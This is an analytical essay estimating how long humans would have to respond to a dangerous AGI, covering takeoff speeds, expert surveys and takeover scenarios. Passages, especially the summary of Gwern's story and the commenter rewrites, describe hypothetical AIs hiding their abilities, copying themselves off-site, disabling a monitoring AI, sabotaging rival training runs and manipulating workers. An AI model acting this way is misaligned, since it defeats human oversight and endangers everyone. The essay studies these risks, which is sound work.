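# How long humans would have to respond to a dangerous AGI

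## What "time to respond" means and which events start and end it

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. People have long worried that such a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and might gather money, computers and influence because those help with almost any goal. If people discovered that they had built a system like this, they would have some amount of time to act before it became too powerful to stop. Estimates relevant to how long they would have range from hours to decades.

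The short estimates come from people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) describes a "hard takeoff" in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. The claim that people would have "a week at most" is a similar estimate. The long estimates come from people who doubt that machines will soon manage without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the writer Timothy Lee debate when AI could keep itself running if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

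Part of that gap is real disagreement about the future. But a good deal of it comes from people timing different things.

### Takeoff and its speed

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps produce the next.

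How much this feedback matters depends on how much of the improving the AI does. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making web searches 10% faster. Google's own staff search the web too, but if they spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a long time to have much effect. Feedback becomes powerful around what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "crossover", the point beyond which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work.

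Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff are separate ideas. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes several kinds of dramatic takeoff. AI might advance quickly, advance faster than past trends would predict, or leave one company or one AI far ahead of the rest. Feedback might drive the advance or fade. A takeoff could be fast but still on trend, with several companies at similar levels and people still doing most of the research.

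The best-known scale of takeoff speed comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks how long the step from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (The scale has no place for weeks, so a takeoff of exactly a week sits at the outer edge of "fast".)

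Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, according to the wording reproduced by AI Impacts, a research group. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be fast compared with an economy that grows by 3% a year, which takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

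The two scales can classify the same events differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deployed it. The economy would then barely change throughout a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test might not feel slow. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output equals human output. If human output is constant, AI output was about 1% of human output four years earlier and about 11% two years earlier. The economy almost exactly doubles over those four years,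 which puts it on the border of Christiano's slow takeoff. But it grows by an average of less than 5% a year for the first two years, which would look like an ordinary boom, and then by 80% over the next two.

Sarma notes that takeoff speed describes how fast the AI's intelligence changes, which may be quite different from how fast the world around it appears to change. People can respond only to what they can see, so neither speed gives the time available for a response.

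### The response window

The quantity that does is the response window. It runs from the moment people recognise the danger to the point of no return, the moment after which they can no longer stop or correct the AI, whether or not they know it:

*response window = time of the point of no return − time of recognition*

People succeed only if

*time to decide + time to carry out the decision < response window*

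People rarely all recognize a danger at once, so the simplest convention is to start counting when someone first correctly identifies it, and to treat convincing everyone else as part of deciding. If an engineer identifies the danger on Tuesday but can't persuade the company's managers until Friday, three days of the time to respond have passed.

In a hypothetical case, an AI reaches human level on 1 March and superintelligence on 1 September, a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Also on 1 September, it finishes copying itself onto so many computers that nobody can remove it, which is the point of no return. The company and the government need three weeks to agree on a shutdown and two weeks to carry it out, 35 days in all.

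For the same takeoff, the length of the window depends on when someone recognises the danger. If that happens on 1 May, the window is 123 days, and the shutdown is complete with 88 days to spare. If it happens on 27 August, the window is five days, and the shutdown is complete a month too late. If it happens on 20 September, the window is minus 19 days, so it is already too late when people begin to respond, though they may not know it.

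Takeoff speed still matters, mainly because a faster takeoff leaves less time for evidence to build up. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that is survivable and visible enough to prompt action. Carlsmith argues that if very little time separates the first serious warning shots from highly capable AI, researchers and governments will have little chance to learn from those incidents. But even a two-day takeoff could leave months to respond if people had recognised the danger beforehand, for instance from tests on weaker systems.

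The time people need to respond matters as much as the time they have. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI-driven feedback greatly sped up technological change, people would have to handle the resulting problems far faster than their institutions normally work. If a government needs a month to reach a decision, a window of one week and a window of three weeks are both too short.

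The formula is a simplification, because the point of no return would probably be a period during which stopping the AI became steadily harder, and its timing would depend partly on what people did. Cutting off the AI's access to computers might delay it, but an AI that detected the preparations might act sooner.

### Capable, unstoppable, self-sufficient

Discussions of AI risk often treat three events as one: the AI becomes very capable, people lose the ability to stop it, and it becomes self-sufficient, meaning that it controls enough machines, energy and industry to maintain and expand itself without human labour. The response window closes when people lose the ability to stop the AI, which may not happen at the same time as either of the other two events.

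A very capable AI might still be stoppable. Carlsmith stresses that the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's ability. By the time such systems exist, people would probably have better ways to detect and contain them, including some that use AI. To get more computing power, an AI might also have to buy, steal or manufacture it, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

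People could also lose control before superintelligence exists. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. So people may have to act before the date forecast for superintelligence.

An AI could also become unstoppable long before it became self-sufficient. Copying itself is the most physical way it could do so. Carlsmith contrasts two cases. In one, a laboratory notices its AI opening a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the other, an AI has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world. In an extreme case, removing every copy might require people to shut down the internet or destroy all existing computers, which they could physically do but might not be willing to, given the damage it would cause.

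Depending on AI also makes it harder to give up. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees that are smarter than humans and can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns for whoever employs them. Even people who thought the chimpanzees were dangerous would find it hard to give them up, especially during a pandemic or while a rival was using them. People could find it similarly hard to give up AI that ran hospitals, banks and armies.

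Some companies or governments might also think the risk is small, or accept it for profit or advantage, and carry on after others had stopped. Whether this counts as a point of no return is debatable, because people who refuse to act can change their minds later. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently frightening failure could prompt globally coordinated bans that would otherwise be out of the question. Refusal becomes final only if it lasts until the AI can defeat even a determined effort to stop it.

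In all of these cases, the AI might still need people to maintain power stations and build chips. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways it could get their labour. Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on humans for key physical tasks.

An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human workers would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore ordinarily have to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction, which is why Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a milestone. An AI might cause extinction earlier if it did not care about its own survival or misjudged what it needed.

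An AI's need for human labour is a reason to expect extinction later, but it doesn't necessarily give people longer to respond. Even if AI needs workers for another 20 years, people could permanently lose power over the future sooner. That loss is Carlsmith's central concern, and an AI might cause it largely by peaceful means, such as selling things people want.

### What the published figures time

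In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple their median forecast. She gives separate dates for AI that can do AI research without people and for AI that can run the whole chain of production behind AI, from chip factories to power plants.

Sarma and colleagues find the same problem across the forecasting literature. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects, so one person can predict AGI by 2030, another can predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. In 2024 wargaming exercises, participants recommended very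 different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

Yet another interval appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson starts from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and predicts about three years from there to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. Set beside the other figures, it looks like this:

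| Estimate or definition | Interval starts | Interval ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast takeoff | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Christiano, slow takeoff | World output begins a four-year doubling | World output begins its first one-year doubling | At least four years |
| Davidson, in Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do all jobs | About three years |
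| Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Cotra: probably within 10 years; Lee: median of 50 years |

None of these intervals starts when people recognise a danger or ends when they lose the ability to act on it. Bostrom's comes closest, but a takeoff of days means a response window of days only if people notice nothing alarming until the takeoff begins and lose the power to stop the AI by about the time it ends.

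## The arguments for a week or less, and what they assume

### Where the week comes from

Nobody appears to have published the exact claim that people would have "a week at most" to respond to a dangerous AGI, so it is best tested as the upper end of the fast-takeoff range. The closest published views are those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in ability, nicknamed "FOOM". One AI would then be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", so the jump could take longer than a week.

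The figure of a week comes from *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post that Yudkowsky wrote the same year. It suggests that an AI might go from below human level to above it in less than a week, and bases this on processor speed. A 2 GHz processor performs two billion operations a second, one after another, so 10¹⁵ operations take 5.8 days and 10¹⁹ take about 158 years. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how many operations an AI would need, but argues that the number probably falls outside that range, because the range covers only four powers of ten out of dozens of possible ones. The takeoff would then last either less than a week or more than a century. If one AI needed more than a century, a quicker one would overtake it.

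Yudkowsky calls this "a pretty naive version" of the argument, and its weak point is the choice of scale. The scale in the post covers about 61 powers of ten, from the Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) to the age of the universe, and the range between a week and a century takes up only 6% of it. But nobody thinks an AI could pass through the human level in a Planck time. If a takeoff must instead last between an hour and a thousand years, and every tenfold range within those limits is equally likely (one to ten days is as likely as ten to a hundred days), then there is a 54% chance that it takes between a week and a century and only a 32% chance that it takes less than a week. Those limits are also arbitrary, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. The arithmetic also includes only the time a processor spends calculating, and leaves out any time the AI spends waiting for experiments,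 new hardware or people.

The claim that an AI could take over the world in a week came from a commenter called Unknown, not from the post itself. Unknown made it while betting with Yudkowsky. Unknown paid $10, and Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without trying to make it safe and the world did not end. When another commenter asked how long the world would have to last for Unknown to win, Unknown settled on a week, because Yudkowsky apparently believed an AI could take over in that time. The *Bets registry* of the online forum LessWrong, which records its members' wagers, lists the bet without a time limit.

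The misunderstanding appeared in a 2010 LessWrong argument, where a member called Unknown wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, a superhuman AI not designed to be safe was guaranteed to destroy the world within a week. Another member objected that Yudkowsky's week was the time an AI might take to become superhuman, not the time it would then need to destroy humanity. Unknown replied that Yudkowsky had never contradicted the one-week limit. The closest thing to a claim of "a week at most" is therefore an opponent's reading of Yudkowsky, which confuses these two periods.

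### Why Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's broader case for speed rests largely on the difference between humans and chimpanzees and doesn't depend on the processor arithmetic. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online discussion, he argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but much less than 10% of the effect on the world. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes and produced an animal that could build nuclear power plants, although its ancestors had only needed to chip stone tools and outwit each other. A small improvement to an AI might likewise make it better at almost everything at once.

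In 2008 Yudkowsky had also made an argument from size: human brains have only four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power. A commenter replied that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as big as ours but are nowhere near as powerful. That is a good reply to the argument from size, but not to the argument from design. The argument from design is weak for another reason, which is that evolution took millions of years to get from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to us. Comparing the two species gives evidence that a small change can have a huge effect, but little evidence about how many days a developer or an AI would need to find such a change.

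Yudkowsky gives a quicker example in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. After about a day of playing Go against itself, AlphaZero, an AI made by Google DeepMind, surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky concludes that AI will not naturally develop at a pace that makes it easy for people to react. But Go is unusually well suited to fast learning, because an AI can quickly play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. Most of the skills an AI would need to take over the world have no such rules.

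The main reply to Yudkowsky is that weaker AIs will come first and give people warning. Christiano takes this view, as the definition of slow takeoff in terms of economic growth suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AIs will come first but doubts that they will give much warning. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that could. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing might exist only two hours before one that can hide everything. He argues that the weaker AI would expect its operators to catch it and so would do nothing, which means people would never see an attack one-tenth as bad as the real one.

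This argument works only if the weaker AI judges its own abilities well. An AI that overestimated its ability to hide would act too early, which would give people a warning. One overconfident copy might be enough to do this, and there may be many AIs, made by different companies and running in thousands of copies.

Yudkowsky also gives an example of how self-improvement might go. A company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs. The company then has the next version improve itself, which makes it better at redesigning AIs. The excited staff give it ten times as many processors, debate whether to alert someone outside the company, and decide not to. The AI becomes general enough to work out that people exist and that it should hide its abilities from them. It builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals more processors, and experiments until it reaches superintelligence.

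Yudkowsky gives no times for these steps and stresses that they are one possibility among many. The staff in this example have suspicions before the AI escapes. If they had acted on their suspicions, they might have had more time to respond than the speed of the later steps suggests.

*AGI Ruin* describes a final attack with self-replicating machines too small to see. The AI designs them and gets the first ones made using existing laboratories and people who don't know they are working for an AI. The machines multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because he argues it would find a plan at least as good.

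In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing by 5% a year until everybody falls over dead "in 3 seconds". This is the most extreme figure in the debate, but it covers only the attack. The AI would first need time to design the machines, have them made and let them spread, and in principle someone could notice. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, points out that Yudkowsky gives no explicit timetable for this preparation, though he implies that people would not have enough time to stop it.

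An advanced AI could also do things that the first dangerous AI could not. A commenter raised this in 2008, saying that Yudkowsky kept arguing that AI would eventually improve much faster than people can follow, while critics were saying that the run-up to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace. Both can be true, in which case people could have years to recognise the danger, followed by a few days in which it would be too late to respond.

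### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 for a takeoff nearly as sudden as Yudkowsky's, but for a different reason. The difference is easiest to see in a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect today's large language models to lead to a fast takeoff usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will be so numerous and quick that optimisation power rises even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low. If so, a fast takeoff needs no great increase in effort, and recursive self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

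Byrnes argues from the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, looks much the same throughout, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in our genome. Yet with that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, that nobody has worked it out yet, and that language models lack it.

Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the new kind of AI does anything impressive. After that, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. According to Byrnes, a comparable step in *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that a human-level AI would need only about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card and would take a couple of weeks to train from scratch.

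Byrnes therefore estimates that zero to two years would pass between the time when the new approach seems irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might pass both milestones, perhaps within the same week. So a week is possible on this view, but it is the extreme case.

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects the new AI to improve more gradually to name a bottleneck that would hold it below superintelligence for years without also stopping it from doing impressive things. One plausible answer is inefficiency. Critics replied that the first version of a new method usually works badly, so someone would probably get it running in a giant data centre, perhaps combined with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A data centre full of AIs doing useful research would already matter, even if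 none of them were superintelligent.

The argument also assumes that language models will remain limited. Byrnes expected them to stay aids to research, much like search engines, and never to do things like found a large business and run it without human help. Byrnes admits this could be wrong. If superintelligence comes from AI that millions of people already use, it is much less likely to take the world by surprise.

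### Seven assumptions behind the week

None of these arguments is enough on its own to show that humans would have a week or less. The full scenario, in which an AI becomes superhuman and defeats humanity before people can respond, depends on seven assumptions.

1. Improvement comes mainly from software. An AI can install a better program in minutes, but better chips have to come from a factory. Training falls somewhere in between, because it is a way of improving software that can keep a large number of chips busy for weeks. If every new version of the AI needed two weeks of training, a week would be too short for even one. The AI would have to improve in some other way, for example by running more copies of itself or rewriting the programs around its neural network. If it needed new chips, the week would become months or years.

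2. The hardware already in place is enough, and the AI can get it. This is less far-fetched than it may sound, since criminals already control millions of hijacked computers. But those computers communicate over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so a large AI might run very slowly on them. If only a few dozen data centres in the world could run the AI properly, their owners could cut the power. People would then keep the ability to stop it until it found somewhere else to run, which might take much longer than a week.

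3. Returns do not diminish soon. Suppose each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then takes twice as long as the first round, so the first round has to be over in three and a half days for everything to fit into a week. If each round takes 90% as long as the one before, the first has to be over in about 17 hours. And if the rounds get longer because the easy improvements run out, the AI might still become superhuman, but it would probably need months or years, and it might stall before it became dangerous.

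4. The AI can hide. Hiding can take the place of speed. If an AI needs a year to become unstoppable and nobody notices for the first 51 weeks, people have one week. If it needs only a week from start to finish, it hardly has to hide at all. So if the AI turns out to be bad at hiding, the response window grows to nearly the full length of the takeoff, which helps people a great deal when the takeoff is slow and very little when it is fast.

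5. The AI can design new physical technology with almost no experiments. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they went quiet after AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, largely did so. But AlphaFold 2 learned from many thousands of protein structures that scientists had already measured, and nobody has measurements of machines that don't exist yet. A commenter on *We will be around in 30 years*, a 2022 post that disputes the fast-takeover story, thinks that powerful nanotechnology is probably possible but that no designer could get it right the first time. The AI would have to build and test each major part, and then test the parts together. Each failure would cost it time and could give it away, so the week would turn into months at least.

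6. Existing laboratories or people will build it. An AI could pay people, deceive them or threaten them, and human criminals do all of these things online already. But deliveries take days, machines break, and people ask questions or take the weekend off. Suppliers could also refuse suspicious orders. Even if the AI's design were perfect, a few ordinary delays would use up the week. And if nobody would build the technology, the AI would first need robots of its own.

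7. People respond slowly. A faster response doesn't lengthen the window, but it could make a week long enough. Yudkowsky's example of slowness is vaccines: researchers can design one in a day, and bureaucracy takes up most of the time after that. If, on the other hand, a government had already decided what to do and could switch off the right data centres within hours, a week would be plenty. It might have to do so more than once, though. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of one developer having an AI that could destroy the world, five others would have one too.

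An AI could shorten the response window to a week even if not all seven assumptions hold. It might pass the point of no return just by copying itself onto too many computers, which requires no new physical technology. It would need such technology to kill everyone quickly and then survive without human workers. People are therefore more likely to lose control within a week than to die within a week.

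If each of the seven assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be 21% if they were independent, and 80% if they were either all true or all false. They are not independent, because an AI clever enough to design new machines without experiments would probably also be good at hiding and at getting people to work for it.

### Scenarios and how long they take

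Some writers have tried to make the fast story concrete by giving it dates. The most detailed attempt is *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which uses ideas from real machine-learning research. It goes roughly like this:

- On the first night, a researcher starts a training run and goes out to a bar. At 3 a.m., with nobody watching, the AI suddenly comes to understand itself as something that acts in the world. It breaks into a badly written website and copies itself onto an outside computer.
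- On Friday and Saturday it exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends several hundred million dollars on rented computing power.
- On Sunday it finds a flaw in the Linux operating system that lets it into about a billion devices.
- On Monday it distracts security researchers by starting online feuds. A government AI works out that something is wrong and tells its overseers to shut everything down. They don't have the authority, so they order a second check, and the escaped AI knocks out the government machine before the check is finished.
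- On Wednesday a few people finally understand what is going on.
- On Thursday network operators begin to shut down parts of the internet. The AI finishes training a much more powerful successor the same day.
- By the second Friday the successor matches or beats the best humans at almost everything. Civilisation ends within about a month.

Everything important in Gwern's scenario happens in about a week, and people have less time than that to respond. Gwern doesn't mark a point of no return. It could be Sunday, when the AI spreads to so many devices that nobody could remove every copy. People understand the danger on Wednesday, so the response window would be minus three days. If the point of no return is Thursday, when the successor is ready, the window is one day. If people recognize the danger on Monday, when the government AI warns them, the window is minus one day for Sunday and three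 days for Thursday.

Small changes to the story would make a large difference. The AI takes up about 50 terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second it could copy itself out in 11 hours, before the researcher is due back in the office the next afternoon. At one gigabit per second it would need more than four and a half days. Gwern also acknowledges that training the successor would normally take so long that people could shut the AI down well before it finished. The AI wins because it discovers a new method that does decades of training in days. Without that discovery, the story might end with people stopping the AI and carrying out a very expensive cleanup.

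The AI considers staying hidden for years, which would give it better odds if nobody had noticed its escape. It acts fast because it wrongly believes its makers may already be hunting for it.

In an online discussion, a commenter rewrote the story with an AI that makes the opposite choice and has no nanotechnology. This AI hides in cloud computers and quietly sabotages any training run that might produce a rival. It sets up companies that employ humans, including one that makes excellent humanoid robots, and attacks once it has its own power supply and factories. The commenter thinks this would take at least one or two years. In the meantime, people would notice only that new AI models had become a bit disappointing.

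A second commenter doubted that people would miss this for years. The robots would have to be capable of nearly every manufacturing job, including smelting metal and fixing the plumbing, and a company that achieved that in a year would attract plenty of attention. (Lee, in the debate with Cotra, thinks AI might always need some people.) If the second commenter is right, the slow version could give people many months to respond. If the AI stays hidden until it attacks, they get no time, even though it needs a hundred times as long as Gwern's AI.

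Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, makes a similar comparison. With nanotechnology, he estimates, an AI would need a few weeks to get the first parts made and a few days for the machines to start multiplying. Without it, the AI would have to secretly take control of a country and build robots that build more robots, which might take about a year, mainly because chips are hard to make. Other countries could see the factories and bomb them. Even the nanotechnology route would take more than a week, so people could have that long to respond if they noticed the AI's first orders.

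Side by side, the estimates look like this:

| Source | What the AI does in this time | Time | When people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* | Goes from below human level to above it | Less than a week | Not stated |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Escapes and trains a superhuman successor | About a week | A day before the successor is ready |
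| Turchin, with nanotechnology | Makes the first self-replicating machines | Several weeks | Probably not before the attack |
| Turchin, with robots | Builds an industry that runs without people | About a year | Possibly during construction |
| Commenter's version of Gwern's story | Prepares an attack using its own robots | At least one or two years | Not before the attack |
| Byrnes | Goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent | 0 to 2 years | Possibly not before superintelligence |

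The longest times in the table don't correspond to the longest warnings. Nanotechnology accounts for most of the difference between estimates of weeks and estimates of years, but whether people have any of that time to respond depends on when they notice the danger.

Scenarios like these help us work out what a set of assumptions implies. Gwern's story makes a reasonable case that if an AI could break into a billion devices in a weekend, the authorities would probably still be discussing what to do when it was too late. But Gwern chose the flaw in Linux, the broken alarms and the new training method, and another author could have chosen differently, so we can't learn from the story how often things would go that way. Adding detail can also mislead readers, because it makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written.

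*We will be around in 30 years* complains that people take a takeover within hours or days for granted and base the rest of their reasoning on it. Nobody can disprove the assumption, because a defender can always say that a superintelligence would think of something we can't. The discussion under the post suggests that the time estimates are very uncertain. Participants began with an AI that needed days to build its factories, then argued over whether it would need months. One of them ended up at 180 days, which would be enough time for governments to do a great deal.

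Defenders have a fair answer to part of this. One replied that the lack of a detailed plan doesn't show that a takeover is impossible, since people less clever than the AI shouldn't expect to predict its plan. Yudkowsky also argues that there are several independent reasons to expect a fast takeoff, any one of which would be enough. A critic who finds a flaw in the nanotechnology scenario has addressed only one route.

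That reply supports the claim that people might have a week or less, because having many fast routes makes a short window more likely. It doesn't support "a week at most", which would require ruling out every slower route, including a robot factory that someone spots in its first month and an overconfident AI that its operators catch a year before it is ready.

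## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Most AI researchers surveyed on the subject think superintelligence is unlikely to follow within two years of human-level AI. If they are right, a takeoff of a week or less is even less likely. But the large surveys included no questions about timescales of days or weeks, and the few experts who answered a question about days disagreed widely.

### Hours, days or five years

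Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, emailed questions about AI to academics and other experts and published their replies (Gyrodiot, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, 2020). He asked how likely a human-level AI would be to make itself massively superhuman within hours, within days and within five years. In the early interviews, the experts had to assume that the AI ran at human speed and had a very fast internet connection. Assuming human speed rules out a common reason for expecting a fast takeoff, that an AI could think much faster than people.

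AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports 37 interviewees. Of the 27 who forecast in reasonable detail when human-level AI would arrive, 10 were AGI researchers and 13 worked in other parts of AI. Kruel wrote to well-known academics, people who had written relevant papers and anyone readers suggested, so the replies don't represent any particular group, and a response rate would not mean much.

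Many of the experts declined to put a number on the speed of takeoff. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave estimates in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. He put the chance that a takeoff would be over within hours at 5%, within days at 50% and within five years at 90%.

This is weaker support for a takeoff of about a week than it seems, because Nilsson had changed the question. He measured intelligence by how many human jobs an AI could do, and took human level to mean about 80% of them. Going from 80% of jobs to nearly all of them is a much smaller step than going from human level to far beyond it. Nilsson also warned that the answers might be hasty. He gave only a 0.01% chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century, so he apparently didn't think a takeoff lasting days would be a disaster.

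At the other extreme, Michael Littman, who works on how machines learn by trial and error, gave essentially zero for hours and days and 1% for five years. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he argues that an AI can't become much more intelligent just by examining itself. It has to try things in the real world and see what works, and five years would leave time for some of that. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 0.01% for both hours and days and 1% for five years. Hector Levesque, who studies how machines represent knowledge, gave no number but called the chances good, while the computer scientist Peter Bentley called the question silly.

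With so few numbers, the experts' reasons are more useful than an average. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, said in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the speed of takeoff depends on when human-level AI arrives. He said that in 1970 all the computers in the world might only just have been able to run one such AI, leaving it no spare computing power to grow. By 2050, he expected, computing should be so cheap that becoming superhuman would probably be trivial. If Hall is right, takeoff will be faster the later AGI arrives.

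Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, expected that a machine that could read and understand text would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. Language models have answered questions about almost any text for years, and they have improved quickly, but not in a single jump like that. Cohen could reply that they don't really understand what they read.

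William Uther, another AI researcher, joked that a human-level AI would behave like a human: "I've had an internet connection for years and I'm not super-human yet." This reply is weak because Uther can't copy himself or edit his own brain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected the people who had built a human-level AI to push it well past human level themselves. If so, people would be closely involved in the early part of the takeoff and would have a better chance of noticing if something was wrong. After that, Legg thought, self-improvement might be very fast or might be impossible.

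Several experts also complained that "human-level" was meaningless. Uther pointed out that AI already beat the best humans at chess but couldn't tidy a child's bedroom. Kruel later asked instead about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A reader thought the answers got much better.

### Two years or thirty

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they polled in 2012 and 2013, 170 (31%) replied.

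Respondents estimated how likely machine intelligence would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions once a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimates were 10% within two years of that point and 75% within 30 years.

Anyone who gives a takeoff of two years or less a 10% chance can't consistently give a takeoff of a week or less a higher chance. At least half of the respondents were therefore committed to 10% or lower for a week or less. We can't tell how much lower, because someone who answered 10% might have thought a takeoff within a week was nearly as likely as one within two years, or that it was impossible.

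The mean for two years was 19%, well above the median, because some people gave much higher figures. People from the AGI conferences gave medians of 15% for two years and 90% for 30 years, compared with 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. Of those invited from the AGI conferences, 65% replied, against 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so the overall figures give more weight to the views of people who had chosen to work on general AI.

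AI Impacts has asked a similar question in three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The largest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies (15%). To keep the survey short, each person got a random selection of the questions, so only 281 answered the one about superintelligence within two years.

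| Survey | People who answered the two-year question | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Up to 170 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 281 | 10% | 60% |

The two-year probability is 10% in every survey, but the surveys used different starting points. Müller and Bostrom measured from when AI could match a typical worker in most professions. AI Impacts measured from when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That leaves a smaller step to superintelligence, so you would expect a higher probability. The surveys reached different kinds of researchers, which could explain why the figures match, but many respondents may instead have chosen 10% to mean "unlikely".

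AI Impacts also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents disagreed widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 26% gave the argument a chance of 20% or less and 12% gave it more than 80%.

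Even people who accept that argument do not predict a week-long takeoff. If progress became ten times faster, a week would bring only ten weeks' worth. Fitting decades of progress into a week would require it to be more than a thousand times faster.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

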